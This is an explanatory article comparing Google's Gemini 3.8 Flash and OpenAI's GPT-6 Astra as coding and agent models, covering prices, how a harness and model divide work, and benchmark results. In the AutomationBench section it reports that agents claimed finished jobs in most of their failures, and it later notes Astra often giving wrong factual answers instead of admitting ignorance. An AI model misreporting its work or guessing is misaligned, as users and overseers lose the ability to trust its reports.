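# Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra: two September 2026 releases for coding and agents, and whether models are separating from the software that runs them

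## The two releases and the parts of a coding agent

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra are large language models, programs that take in text (and often images) and produce text in reply. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September 2026, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Both companies presented their model as able to complete programming, browser or spreadsheet jobs that take many steps, with little supervision. Google describes the purpose of its model as "long-horizon software engineering, autonomous agents, and complex enterprise workflows" on its developer page, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*.

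To do such a job, a language model needs another program to open the files, run the code and pass the results back. Anyone who buys a coding tool buys both the model and that program, and during 2026 some people in the industry argued that the two were becoming separate products.

### Who could use which model, and when

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash to its customers in a single day. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists the release date as 2 September and the launch stage as general availability, meaning a finished product rather than a preview. According to the technology site tbreak, paying subscribers had it in the Gemini app, and it also ran in Google Search's AI Mode and in Google Sheets. Developers could use it through Google's API, which lets other programs send requests to the model, and in Antigravity, Google's software for running agents. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Gemini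 3.8 Flash is out with a new focus on cybersecurity* that only a companion model for security work, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, had restricted access.

Gemini 3.8 Flash came out three weeks after its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash (Li, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 Flash rolling out three weeks after last release*), and Oberoi counted three Flash models in six weeks. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* places Flash in the middle of Google's range, between the Pro models, which Google builds for deep reasoning, and the cheaper Flash-Lite models. The Pro model in the guide's comparison is Gemini 3.1 Pro, still in preview, so Google's middle model was several version numbers ahead of its top one.

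OpenAI released Astra in stages. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that a "limited set of organizations" would get the model that day and everyone else "over the coming days". The first customers came from Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026); wider access was delayed because the model is skilled at attacking software. On 4 September, Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that Business customers and subscribers on the $100 and $200 monthly Pro plans were getting access. The $20 Plus plan followed on 5 September, according to Küstür (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra artık ChatGPT Plus’a geliyor*. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 8 September as the launch date on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. On 13 September, Parvez (2026) wrote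 *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* for people who were still waiting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a "messy" rollout, and the company offered subscribers usage resets as compensation, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*.

The date of API access is less certain. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the model under 3 September, but in its launch post that day the company described API access as still to come. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about most new models, had not yet tried it when he wrote *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), and he referred to what it was "going to be" priced at. The changelog entry probably marks the day OpenAI published the documentation and gave the selected organisations access. The two announcements came a day apart, but for someone on a $20 ChatGPT plan the gap between the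 releases was at least three days.

Throughout its launch post, OpenAI compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released on 9 July as the strongest of a family of three. Astra is above Sol, at the top of OpenAI's range, so comparing its specifications with those of Gemini 3.8 Flash means comparing OpenAI's most expensive general model with a mid-priced Google one. The specifications come from Google's developer page and price list and from OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, which has the same title as the launch post.

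| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 2 September 2026, general | From 3 September 2026, staged |
| Predecessor | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Place in range | Middle | Top |
| Accepts | Text, images, audio, video, PDF | Text, images |
| Context window | 1,048,576 tokens | 1,050,000 tokens |
| Longest output | 65,536 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Effort levels | low, medium, high | low, medium, high, xhigh, max |
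| List price, million input tokens | $0.75; $1.50 from 1 January 2027 | $10 |
| List price, million output tokens | $3.75; $7.50 from 1 January 2027 | $50 |

A token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can work with at one time. The two windows are nearly the same size, but OpenAI's figure of 1,050,000 tokens covers both input (922,000) and output (128,000), while Google's covers input only. Either window would hold the code of a fair-sized program.

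Both companies had released newer models by December 2026. Google's *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon* introduces one of them to developers. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra for complex coding and professional work, on 29 September.

### What a token costs

The lower Gemini prices are introductory and will double on 1 January 2027. Until then, Astra costs about 13 times as much as Gemini per token for both input and output. After that, it will cost about 7 times as much.

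The price gap widens for very long prompts. Once a request passes 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the whole request. Google's price list has no such increase for 3.8 Flash. A developer who sends Astra a 300,000-token prompt in the autumn of 2026 pays nearly 27 times Google's rate for input and 20 times its rate for output.

Much of this ratio reflects the tier each model belongs to. Willison noted that Astra's price matches that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, which he took to be its direct competitors. The price change from each company's previous model is perhaps more telling. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* gives Gemini 3.7 Flash the same introductory and later rates as 3.8 Flash, so Google's customers saw no increase. OpenAI's changelog records that it cut GPT-5.6 Sol to $4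 and $20 on 21 August, so customers who moved up to Astra two weeks later paid two and a half times as much per token.

The cost of a finished job depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price per token. Google Cloud acknowledges that 3.8 Flash uses more tokens than 3.7 Flash to achieve its better accuracy, and suggests the older model to customers who want to spend less. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, says that Astra's estimated cost per task was lower than that of earlier models, even though its tokens are more expensive.

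### One bug fix, step by step

A coding agent is a model and a program that together read, change, run and test code over many steps without a person directing each one. In an invented example, a hotel's booking system charges for one night too few when a guest stays from 28 February to 1 March 2028, because the function that counts nights uses a fixed table of month lengths and doesn't account for leap years. A developer pastes the guest's complaint into a coding tool and asks for a fix.

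The complaint goes to the harness, the program around the model that gives it context and tools, carries out its actions and returns the results. The harness first assembles a request from the complaint, its own standing instructions, perhaps a list of the project's files, and any notes the project keeps for agents (often in a file named AGENTS.md). It adds a description of each available tool, such as searching the code, reading a file, applying an edit or running a command. Then it sends the request through the API.

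The model layer, at the other end, is the trained language model, which customers reach through the API and pay for by the token. The model uses the bundle to produce a short piece of structured text requesting that the search tool be run on the phrase "count nights". Nothing has happened yet on the developer's machine. For tools that a developer defines, OpenAI says, "Your application still executes the tool". The harness may check whether the user allows that kind of action. It then runs the search and sends back the results.

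Google Cloud requires each tool result to have the same identifier and name as its call, and the number of results to match the number of calls. If a call has no matching result, for example because the user cancelled it, the harness has to repair the record before it can continue.

The search result names a file. The model outputs a request to read it, and the harness returns the text, which includes the faulty table listing 28 days for February. The model writes an edit that adds a day every fourth year, and the harness applies it to the file. The model then outputs a request to run the project's tests. The harness runs them, and one fails because the new code treats 2100 as a leap year, which it is not. After the harness returns the failure message, the model writes a better rule, the harness applies it, and the tests pass.

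Now the model sends a message with no tool request, so the harness ends the loop and shows the developer the changed lines. The harness could have stopped the loop earlier, after a set number of steps or when the bill reached a limit.

The model chose what to look at, what to change and when to stop, while the harness controlled what information the model received and what it could do to the machine. Either can cause a failure. If the harness had left out the tests, or had cut the failure message short to save tokens, the same model might have stopped without fixing the bug about 2100.

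This job needed only one agent. Larger jobs often use an orchestration layer, which is software that divides work among agents or models, chooses which model does what, and checks the results. In the hotel's case, it might have given the fix to a cheap model and then started a second agent, running on a stronger model, to review the change. Some writers use "orchestration" more broadly to include the harness.

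A company can move a function from one layer to another. OpenAI trained Astra to divide a job and hand parts of it to subagents, so the model now does some of the orchestration, although OpenAI warns that Astra may delegate less often than a developer would like. Memory depends on both the model and the harness. When a long session fills the context window, harnesses have usually had the session summarised, which loses detail. Alongside Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental alternative in Codex, its own harness, in which the model keeps notes from one window to the next and can search the earlier windows. For this to work, the harness must store the old windows, and the model must take useful notes and look things up when needed.

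### Effort levels and the bill for a loop

Each request also has an effort level, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers and therefore how many tokens it uses. Gemini 3.8 Flash has three levels, with medium as the default, and Astra has five. The level names are not comparable between the two models, since "high" is the top setting on Gemini 3.8 Flash and the middle one on Astra. Google charges for reasoning tokens at the output price. Vercel, which sells access to many companies' models through one gateway, says that other providers typically count reasoning tokens as output too.

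The user or the harness picks the effort level. On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI added a way to change it in the middle of a conversation. A harness could search for the hotel's faulty function on low effort, then switch to high after the test fails.

Most of the tokens in a loop, however, are input. The model needs the earlier steps in its context at every new step, so the user pays for the same text repeatedly. Suppose the hotel fix takes 20 requests, each averaging 40,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, for a total of 800,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. At the autumn 2026 prices, the fix would cost about 68 cents on Gemini 3.8 Flash and $9 on Astra, and input would account for almost nine-tenths of the cost in both cases.

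Both companies reduce these costs with caching. They store the processed beginning of a prompt and charge a tenth of the normal input price to read it again. If nine-tenths of the input in the example came from the cache, the Astra bill would drop to about $2.70, including OpenAI's surcharge for writing to the cache, and the Gemini bill would drop to about 19 cents, plus a small charge for storage. The saving depends largely on the harness, because a harness that rewrites the start of the prompt at each step loses the discount. Two tools can therefore produce quite different bills with the same model at the same list price. The example also assumes that both models need the same number of steps, which only tests can establish.

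### The claim that the layers are separating

Matt Ball of the coding-tool company Augment Code made the claim clearly five months before either release, in *The era of single-model engineering is over* (Ball, 2026). He argues that the tool and the model are separate layers, although most teams think of them as one thing. They are more or less one thing when a tool depends on a single provider, because its makers have fitted the prompts, code retrieval and agent behaviour to one model. But if a company builds the harness and orchestration to work with any provider, he says, changing the model "means toggling a setting". Ball thinks customers will want this because the lead keeps changing, by his count three times in thirteen months. In September, commentators pointed to Kilo Code's plugin for the JetBrains programming editors as a sign that models and tools were separating.

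Ball's company sells a harness and an orchestration layer and buys its models from others, so it would do well in the future he describes. A year earlier he argued that a menu of models was a design failure, and he admits he has changed his mind. He also defines the harness more narrowly than the hotel example does, as what feeds the model context from the code, and puts execution under orchestration. Feeding context is arguably easier to make independent of the model than calling tools, since a relevant file is relevant whichever model reads it, while providers have different rules for tool calls.

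The claim combines two kinds of separation, and one can occur without the other. Technical separation means that one model can replace another in the same harness without rework or an unexpected loss of quality. Commercial separation means that different companies sell the model and the software that directs it, and customers can combine them freely.

The companies' own upgrade instructions suggest that switching models takes more technical work than changing one setting. A developer who moves a harness to Astra has to remove settings for randomness and send tool calls through OpenAI's newer Responses interface, because OpenAI does not support them for this model in the older Chat Completions interface. Google Cloud tells developers moving to Gemini 3.8 Flash from either of the two previous Flash models to replace numerical reasoning budgets with named levels and to delete any half-written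 model replies from the conversation history. Switching between companies, rather than upgrading within one company's range, also requires a change of request format unless a gateway translates the requests. Vercel's gateway does some of this translation, converting effort levels into token budgets and back.

Software can handle differences in format, and it has to be written only once. Differences in behaviour are harder to deal with. OpenAI says Astra is more likely than earlier OpenAI models to stop and ask a question where they would have made an assumption, and it supplies several paragraphs of prompt text for developers who want Astra to carry on. If Astra runs overnight in an unattended harness, the job could stall waiting for an answer even though every request is valid. That would be a failure of technical separation even though the toggle worked.

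Commercially, though, OpenAI and Google were each selling their model on its own and packaged with their own harness at the same time. An executive at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, said in OpenAI's post that Cognition put Astra into its own harness on launch day. The executive called this "integrating", which doesn't show how much work it took. A week later, OpenAI released a test version of a service that rents out the Codex harness, with OpenAI managing the sessions. Google made Gemini 3.8 Flash the default in Antigravity as soon as the model came out.

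A toolmaker could therefore offer models from a dozen companies and still need engineers to adjust the prompts for each, so the models would be commercially separate from the harness without being very separate technically. Technical separation is also possible without commercial separation. Two models might be fully interchangeable inside a harness whose owner allows only one of them, or makes the other much more expensive to use. Researchers can test technical separation by swapping models inside a fixed harness and measuring the results, but this cannot show what customers will buy or which combinations the companies will allow.

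## What Google's and OpenAI's launch results show

Each company announced its model with a table of benchmark scores, which compare models on fixed tasks marked in a fixed way. The announcements suggest that both models improved most over their predecessors in coding and agent work. The scores roughly support this for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with one exception in biology, but only partly for Astra. Astra gained a great deal on long jobs with tools and almost nothing on one of the main coding tests, and it also made large gains in areas that are neither coding nor agent work.

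### What the benchmarks ask a model to do

Datacurve's *DeepSWE* tests how well coding agents change existing software. The agent gets a written request and a copy of a real open-source project, and works until it commits its changes. The grading program applies those changes to a clean copy of the project and runs tests that the agent has never seen. These tests check what the software does, so a solution can pass without matching any of the reference solution's internal details. Version 1.1 has 113 tasks in five programming languages, each marked pass or fail. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the tasks were written from scratch for 91 projects, and the solutions were never submitted to those projects. The answers are therefore less likely to be in a model's training data. On the public leaderboard, every model runs in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, without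 internet access, and attempts the full set four times.

In Terminal-Bench, an agent controls a computer by typing text commands at a command line. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks in software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, which are harder and cover a wider range. Most of them come from version 3.0, where the files an agent may have to produce include chip designs, computer-checked proofs, music scores and CAD files. A separate program then checks the files. OpenAI lists version 4.0 under "Coding" in its results, while Google's launch table describes it as a test of general agents, so a gain on it can support either half of the claim.

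Code can pass every test and still be rejected by a project's maintainers, for instance because it ignores their conventions. FrontierCode, a private benchmark from Cognition, is meant to test whether maintainers would accept an agent's change into the project, according to *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, a page from the testing company Artificial Analysis that also covers other benchmarks.

The other two benchmarks involve little or no programming. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a paper from XLANG Lab, introduced 108 desktop jobs that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an old web portal by following a PDF tutorial, reading the right amount off messy receipts, tracing the order through email and a bank account, and finding an employee detail in an earlier report. Partway through, a new email changes the situation, and the agent can settle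 one inconsistency only by asking the user. *OSWorld 2.0* defines one score as the share of jobs completed in full and another that gives partial credit for checkpoints, which average about 27 per job.

AutomationBench comes from Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications. Shepard and Salimans (2026) argued in *AutomationBench* that earlier tests rarely required an agent to work across several applications, find the right API functions and follow a written policy all at once. The agent in their benchmark has no screen and sends requests directly to simulated applications, of which there are 47. In the example on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, a user asks the agent to mark the Meridian Corp deal as won and notify the right team. The customer database has three companies with "Meridian" in their names, the spreadsheets contain out-of-date exchange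 rates and account tiers, and the rule about whom to notify is in an email that the request doesn't mention. The agent cannot ask questions. It passes only if all six conditions hold at the end, including three about teams that should *not* have received the notice. The grader ignores the agent's own report. In an analysis of earlier models, Zapier found that the agent had declared the job done in 72% to 91% of failures, depending on the model.

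### Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

The table below shows some of the scores OpenAI published for the two models. Point gains are hard to compare when one test starts at 20% and another at 90%, so the last column shows the share of the gap between Sol's score and 100% that Astra closed.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Sol | Astra | Gain in points | Distance made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Research at a command line | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 | 54% |
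| AutomationBench | Office work across applications | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 | 28% |
| MRCR v2, 512K–1M tokens | Retrieval from very long texts | 73.8% | 96.3% | 22.5 | 86% |
| Internal database migration | Coding | 42.7% | 63.9% | 21.2 | 37% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Varied jobs at a command line | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 | 33% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Locating items on a screen | 76.9% | 92.7% | 15.8 | 68% |
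| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 | 86% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline, partial credit | Desktop work | 65.7% | 72.6% | 6.9 | 20% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Mergeable code changes | 47.5% | 53.3% | 5.8 | 11% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional software | 53.6% | 59.3% | 5.7 | 12% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Changes to existing software | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 | 5% |

Four of the five largest point gains in this selection are on tests where the agent takes many steps with tools. The largest is on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 research tasks written by scientists, where Astra's score is nearly three times Sol's. That supports the claim about agents, but Astra gained less than six points on Agents' Last Exam, which also tests agents and covers a broad range of work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes it as more than 1,000 tasks from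 experts in 55 professional subfields, in which agents operate real software.

The coding results are even more uneven. If OpenAI ran each DeepSWE task four times, as the leaderboard does, each model made 452 attempts and Astra passed about six more than Sol. That difference is too small to establish any improvement. On OpenAI's own database migration tasks, which outsiders can't inspect, Astra gained 21 points. The DeepSWE result is probably more relevant to a developer who mostly asks an agent to change an existing codebase, and it gives little reason to upgrade.

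The FrontierCode gain may be partly due to instructions. OpenAI ran Astra with an extra message, similar to part of the one Codex sends, which told it to follow the project's conventions, avoid unnecessary test files and reuse existing utilities. The message ended, "The goal is clean, mergeable code," which is what FrontierCode measures. OpenAI says it did not optimise the message for the benchmark, and Codex users get a similar one, so the score may reflect the results they will see. The score is less useful for comparing two models, because OpenAI mentions the message only for Astra. Even with the message, Astra scored 53.3%, no better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (53.5%) or Claude Opus 5 (53.4%).

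A benchmark's scoring method also affects how large a gain looks. Suppose an AutomationBench task has six conditions, all of which a model must meet to pass. A model that meets each one 75% of the time, independently of the others, will pass about 18% of tasks, which is Sol's score. If it meets each condition 86% of the time, it will pass about 40%, close to Astra's score. An 11-point improvement on each condition therefore raises the task score by more than 20 points. With partial credit, the score would rise by only 11 points. So Astra's gains of 7 points on OSWorld 2.0 and 23 points on AutomationBench are less different than they look.

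Partial credit, by contrast, makes the level of performance look high. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 is a partial-credit score, not the share of jobs it finished. A model that reached 20 of 27 equal checkpoints on every job would score 74% without finishing any. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the best agent at the time, running on Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% partial credit but completed only 20.6% of the jobs. The paper attributes this to agents that lost track of a stated constraint, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, or skipped the final check. Each of these mistakes may lose only a checkpoint or two but still leave the final result, such as an expense claim, wrong.

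Astra improved on Sol more in speed than in score. In OpenAI's simulations, it took about 40 minutes per OSWorld job, compared with about 75 for Sol. OpenAI also reports that computer tasks on another benchmark, Mind2Web, now finish 1.9 times as fast as before, but that figure combines the new model with an update to the Codex harness, and OpenAI does not say how much each contributed. A customer who used Astra in another company's harness might get only the model's part of the speed-up.

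The main difficulty for the claim is that Astra also gained a lot elsewhere. Among the results in the table, it improved most at reading very long texts and at mathematics. It also went from 0.19 to 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect, at turning images of string quartet scores into musical notation. The largest jump OpenAI reported, from 17.8% to 99.9%, was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Some of these abilities surely help an agent. A model that can locate a small button can click on it, and one that can find a detail in half a million tokens is less likely to miss a constraint. The agent gains may therefore come partly from general ones.

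Anthropic's models show a similar pattern in the same table. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 11 points higher than Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 31 points higher on Terminal-Bench Science, but slightly lower on DeepSWE (67.4% against 69.9%). Five of the six models in OpenAI's table scored between 69.9% and 74.1% on DeepSWE. The scores alone don't show whether the best models have become about equally good at this kind of work or the remaining tasks are hard in a way that the 2026 improvements did not address.

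### Gemini 3.8 Flash against 3.7 Flash

Google compared its new model with one that was three weeks old, so smaller gains are to be expected. The scores come from Google Cloud's developer's guide and from *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026), which reproduces the table Google published at launch.

| Benchmark | Work tested | 3.7 Flash | 3.8 Flash | Change in points | Published in |
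|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMysteryBench, harder half | Bioinformatics | 43.5% | 56.5% | +13.0 | Launch table |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Jobs at a command line | 81.6% | 90.8% | +9.2 | Developer's guide |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Jobs at a command line | 85.8% | 89.4% | +3.6 | Launch table |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Changes to existing software | 65.3% | 73.7% | +8.4 | Launch table |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | Desktop work | 50.6% | 59.0% | +8.4 | Launch table |
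| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Varied jobs at a command line | 11.2% | 19.1% | +7.9 | Launch table |
| τ³-bench Banking | Customer support with tools | 30.9% | 38.1% | +7.2 | Developer's guide |
| SWE-Atlas | Coding | 48.0% | 51.9% | +3.9 | Developer's guide |
| Vals Finance Agent v2 | Financial analysis | 59.0% | 61.4% | +2.4 | Launch table |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Coding | 60.4% | 61.6% | +1.2 | Developer's guide |
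| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level exam questions | 45.7% | 45.4% | −0.3 | Developer's guide |

Apart from the bioinformatics result, all the gains of seven points or more are in coding or agent work. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, did not change, and on HLE-Verified, a corrected version of that exam, it rose only from 53.6% to 54.9%. The chart-reading score rose by less than two points. One would expect this pattern if Google had taught the model to work better without teaching it many new facts.

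Google published two different results for Terminal-Bench 2.1. The score rises by 9.2 points in the developer's guide and by 3.6 in the launch table. Most of the discrepancy comes from the older model, whose score differs by more than four points between the two sources, while the new model's differs by 1.4. A change of harness, effort level or number of runs could explain this. Each of the 89 tasks is worth about 1.1 points, so the two reported gains differ by about five tasks. The new model scores higher in both sources, but the guide's figure is not a reliable measure of the gain.

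Gemini 3.8 Flash's coding gains, like Astra's, depend on the test. Its score rose by more than eight points on DeepSWE but only about one on SWE-Bench Pro, although both contain software engineering tasks. DeepSWE was the test on which Astra hardly improved. The difference is largely due to the starting points, since Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 65.3% on DeepSWE and had room to catch up with models already above 70%.

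### Equal on DeepSWE, far apart on Terminal-Bench 4.0

OpenAI included Gemini 3.8 Flash in some rows of its own table, so the model can be compared directly with Astra. The two are nearly level on DeepSWE, where Astra scored 74.1% and Gemini 73.8%, a difference of one or two passes in 452 attempts. They are also close on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 96.0% and 95.3%. Astra leads by about 10 points on FrontierCode Main, with the help of the extra message, and by 11 on a test of answers to medical professionals. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 57.9% and Gemini 19.1%. The organisers run each task five times, and the percentages fit 191 and 63 passes out of 330.

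Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* leads with the DeepSWE results and accurately says that the mid-priced model "outperforms most larger frontier models" on that benchmark. That advantage does not extend to Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Gemini also trailed Sol (37.3%) and Claude Opus 5 (51.8%) in Google's table.

DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 differ in several ways. Every DeepSWE task gives the agent an existing project and a description of a change to make. The agent can tell from the existing code which language and style to use. A Terminal-Bench 4.0 task might call for a working chip design or a repaired database, and the agent may have to find out what a good result looks like before it can produce one. Terminal-Bench also allows agents to use the internet, so they can install tools and read documentation.

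The benchmarks also differ in their harnesses. DeepSWE's leaderboard uses one harness for all models, while Terminal-Bench's version 3.0 leaderboard ran OpenAI's models in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code and xAI's Grok 4.5 in Cursor's command-line tool. If the version 4.0 scores come from similar pairings, the gap between 57.9% and 19.1% is between two combinations of model and harness. I would be surprised if the harness accounted for most of those 39 points, because Gemini was also well behind Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 in Google's table (59.0% against 75.4%). But DeepSWE, on which the two models tie, is the cleaner comparison of the models themselves.

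Gemini scored 90.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 19.1% on a later version, whose tasks are new and much harder. Version 2.1 is a corrected form of 2.0, on which every model scored below 65% when *Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced it. By the summer of 2026 the best models had solved most of it, so the organisers collected 74 harder and longer tasks for version 3.0. All the models they ran on both versions scored much lower on the new one. Claude Fable 5 fell from 83.8% to 33.8%, GPT-5.6 Terra from 78.4% to 20.8%, and Grok 4.5 from 79.3% to 17.8%. A drop of about 50 to 60 points was normal, and Gemini's was about 70.

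Version 4.0 is much closer to 3.0. It is called 4.0 because Terminal-Bench raises the first number after any change that requires running the models again. Terminal-Bench removed eight of the 74 tasks, two of them because all the newest models always solved them, and fixed 19 others. It also gave every task the same eight-hour limit, and with that limit the strongest models rarely or never ran out of time. A low score on 4.0 is unlikely to mean that the agent was cut off while making good progress.

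Task length explains some of the fall. If a short task has 5 stages and a long one has 80, a model that completes each stage correctly 98% of the time will finish about 90% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones. A model that gets 99.3% of stages right will finish about 97% and 57%. The gap between the two models is small on short tasks but almost 40 points on long ones. Real agents can go back and repair their mistakes, so they should do better than this calculation predicts, but it shows why small differences in reliability matter so much on long tasks.

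Longer chains of the same stages cannot be the whole explanation, though. In Google's launch table, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score 89.4%, 89.1% and 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but 19.1%, 51.8% and 37.3% on 4.0. If 4.0 differed only in having longer chains, the three scores should have stayed close together. Part of the reason they didn't may be that 2.1 has become too easy to separate good models, and that all three fail on much the same few tasks. The rest is presumably that 4.0 covers a wider range of work, so skill at ordinary programming helps less.

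Google's later models did much better. By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a point ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the weakness was specific to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Google's explanation of the gains

Google attributed the improvement to what it called a core design choice: "3.8 Flash works harder." Google said the model takes extra reasoning steps and calls tools repeatedly on complex tasks. In the hotel example, this might mean rerunning the tests after the last edit, or looking for other places that used the faulty table, when 3.7 Flash would have stopped. Zeeb cites an estimate that the extra work adds roughly 30% to the output per task.

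The scores fit this explanation fairly well. Extra checking helps most when the agent can get evidence of a mistake from its environment, such as a failed test. It helps much less on exam questions, because the model has nothing to check a wrong answer against. The model card is also consistent with this explanation. Google describes 3.8 Flash as based on 3.7 Flash and refers readers to the older model's card for the architecture, training data and hardware. The three weeks between releases were plausibly enough to add a new way of working to an existing model. If so, some of the gain comes from extra work that customers pay for, and a harness that made 3.7 Flash keep checking might have produced part of it. Google did not publish a comparison with 3.7 Flash run that way.

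Persistence also has limits. It helped Gemini little on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the score rose from 11.2% to only 19.1%. If an agent has misunderstood what a chip design needs, rerunning its own checks will not necessarily reveal the mistake.

Google gave two further causes. The first is "long-running agentic loops" that repeatedly evaluated and refined the models during development. This means Google used agents to do part of the work of improving the model, but it did not say which part or how much of the gain came from it. The second is training in cybersecurity, which Google says helped improve coding and reasoning in general. Help Net Security's *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash takes on bigger AI models* attributes the explanation to Tulsee Doshi, who manages the product, and Raluca Ada Popa, who leads security for Gemini.

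The cybersecurity claim is plausible. To find a vulnerability, a model has to read unfamiliar code, guess where it breaks, and test the guess, often many times. Those skills should also be useful for ordinary debugging. Zeeb thinks the results are consistent with the claim, because the largest gains over 3.7 Flash are in adversarial work with many steps. But the largest gain in the launch table is in bioinformatics, which has no adversary, and other training that rewarded persistence could have produced the same gains in coding. To find out whether the security tasks caused the gains, Google would have to train the same model without them and compare the two.

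OpenAI was less specific about Astra. It credited years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and for office tasks it mentioned "targeted training for professional environments". OpenAI may have put its new effort into office work because its models could already handle most coding requests, which could explain why the AutomationBench score rose so much more than the DeepSWE score.

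## What outside tests found about quality and cost

Google and OpenAI chose which results to publish in their launch tables, but Artificial Analysis ran both models itself at release and recorded the cost. Its first overall scores for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Astra were two points apart. Later in September, it found that Astra cost less than three times as much per task as Gemini, although Astra's tokens cost 13 times as much.

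### Two indexes that measure different things

At both launches, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index was a weighted average of nine tests. Agent work counted for 34% of the score, coding and scientific reasoning for 24% each, and general ability for 18%, according to Artificial Analysis's version history. Four of the tests were Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The other five covered office work, scientific programming, research physics, long documents, and factual recall with a penalty for wrong guesses. In Terminal-Bench, every model ran in the same harness.

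Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes a second index, in which each entry is a model running in a particular agent. Astra is tested in Codex, for example, and Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code. This index therefore measures a combination that a developer could install, whereas the Intelligence Index comes closer to measuring the model alone. The Coding Agent Index gives equal weight to three benchmarks, which in September were DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas-QnA. In the last of these, the agent traces how a program works and answers questions about it. Each agent attempts every task three times, and an attempt that ends in an error, a time-out or a refusal scores zero.

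### Scores that moved when the index changed

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59 on the Intelligence Index at launch, three points above Gemini 3.7 Flash, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). Most of the gain came from agent tests. The largest improvement was 12 points on τ³-Banking, compared with the seven Google reported. These outside results support Google's account of where the model improved.

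Willison quoted the company's finding that Astra scored 61 at launch, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. On the Coding Agent Index, Astra scored 67, two points above Sol.

The next day Artificial Analysis changed the Intelligence Index. It removed GPQA Diamond, which the best models had nearly solved, and added AA-Briefcase, with tasks from long office projects, and GDP.pdf, which requires reasoning over long professional documents. It also doubled the share of the score that depends on private material, to 40%, to make the index harder to game. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back changes to keep the index stable during recent launches. Astra led Sol by four points on the new version. By 9 September a further update had replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with version 4.0 and τ³-Banking with AutomationBench, and Astra's lead had grown to six points, 53 to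 47. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that this put Astra level with Fable 5.1.

Within a week, the index went from showing no improvement of Astra over Sol to showing a clear one, though neither model had changed. Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared, so Astra's fall from 61 to 53 does not mean it got worse. The later versions are probably the better guide, since easy tests cannot distinguish between strong models. But the size of Astra's lead depends on which tests the index includes and how it weights them.

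Under the index's published weights, about 1.9 of the six points come from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which counts for 10% of the index and on which Astra led Sol by 19 points. Another two points come from a measure of guessing that counts for 5%. When Astra could not answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time instead of admitting it did not know, against 92% for Sol. So about a third of the overall lead is not directly related to coding or agents, and the separate results are more useful for choosing a coding agent.

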